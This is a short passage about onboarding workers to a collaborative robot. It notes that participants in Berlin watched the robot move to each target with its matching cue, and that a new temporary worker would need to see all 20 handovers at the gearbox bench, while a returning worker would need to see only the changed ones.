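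A short demonstration could bring a worker up to date. In Berlin, participants watched the robot move to every target with the matching cue before they began. A temporary worker on a first shift would need to see all 20 handovers, which would take less than seven minutes at the gearbox bench's normal pace. A returning worker would need to see only the ones that had changed.
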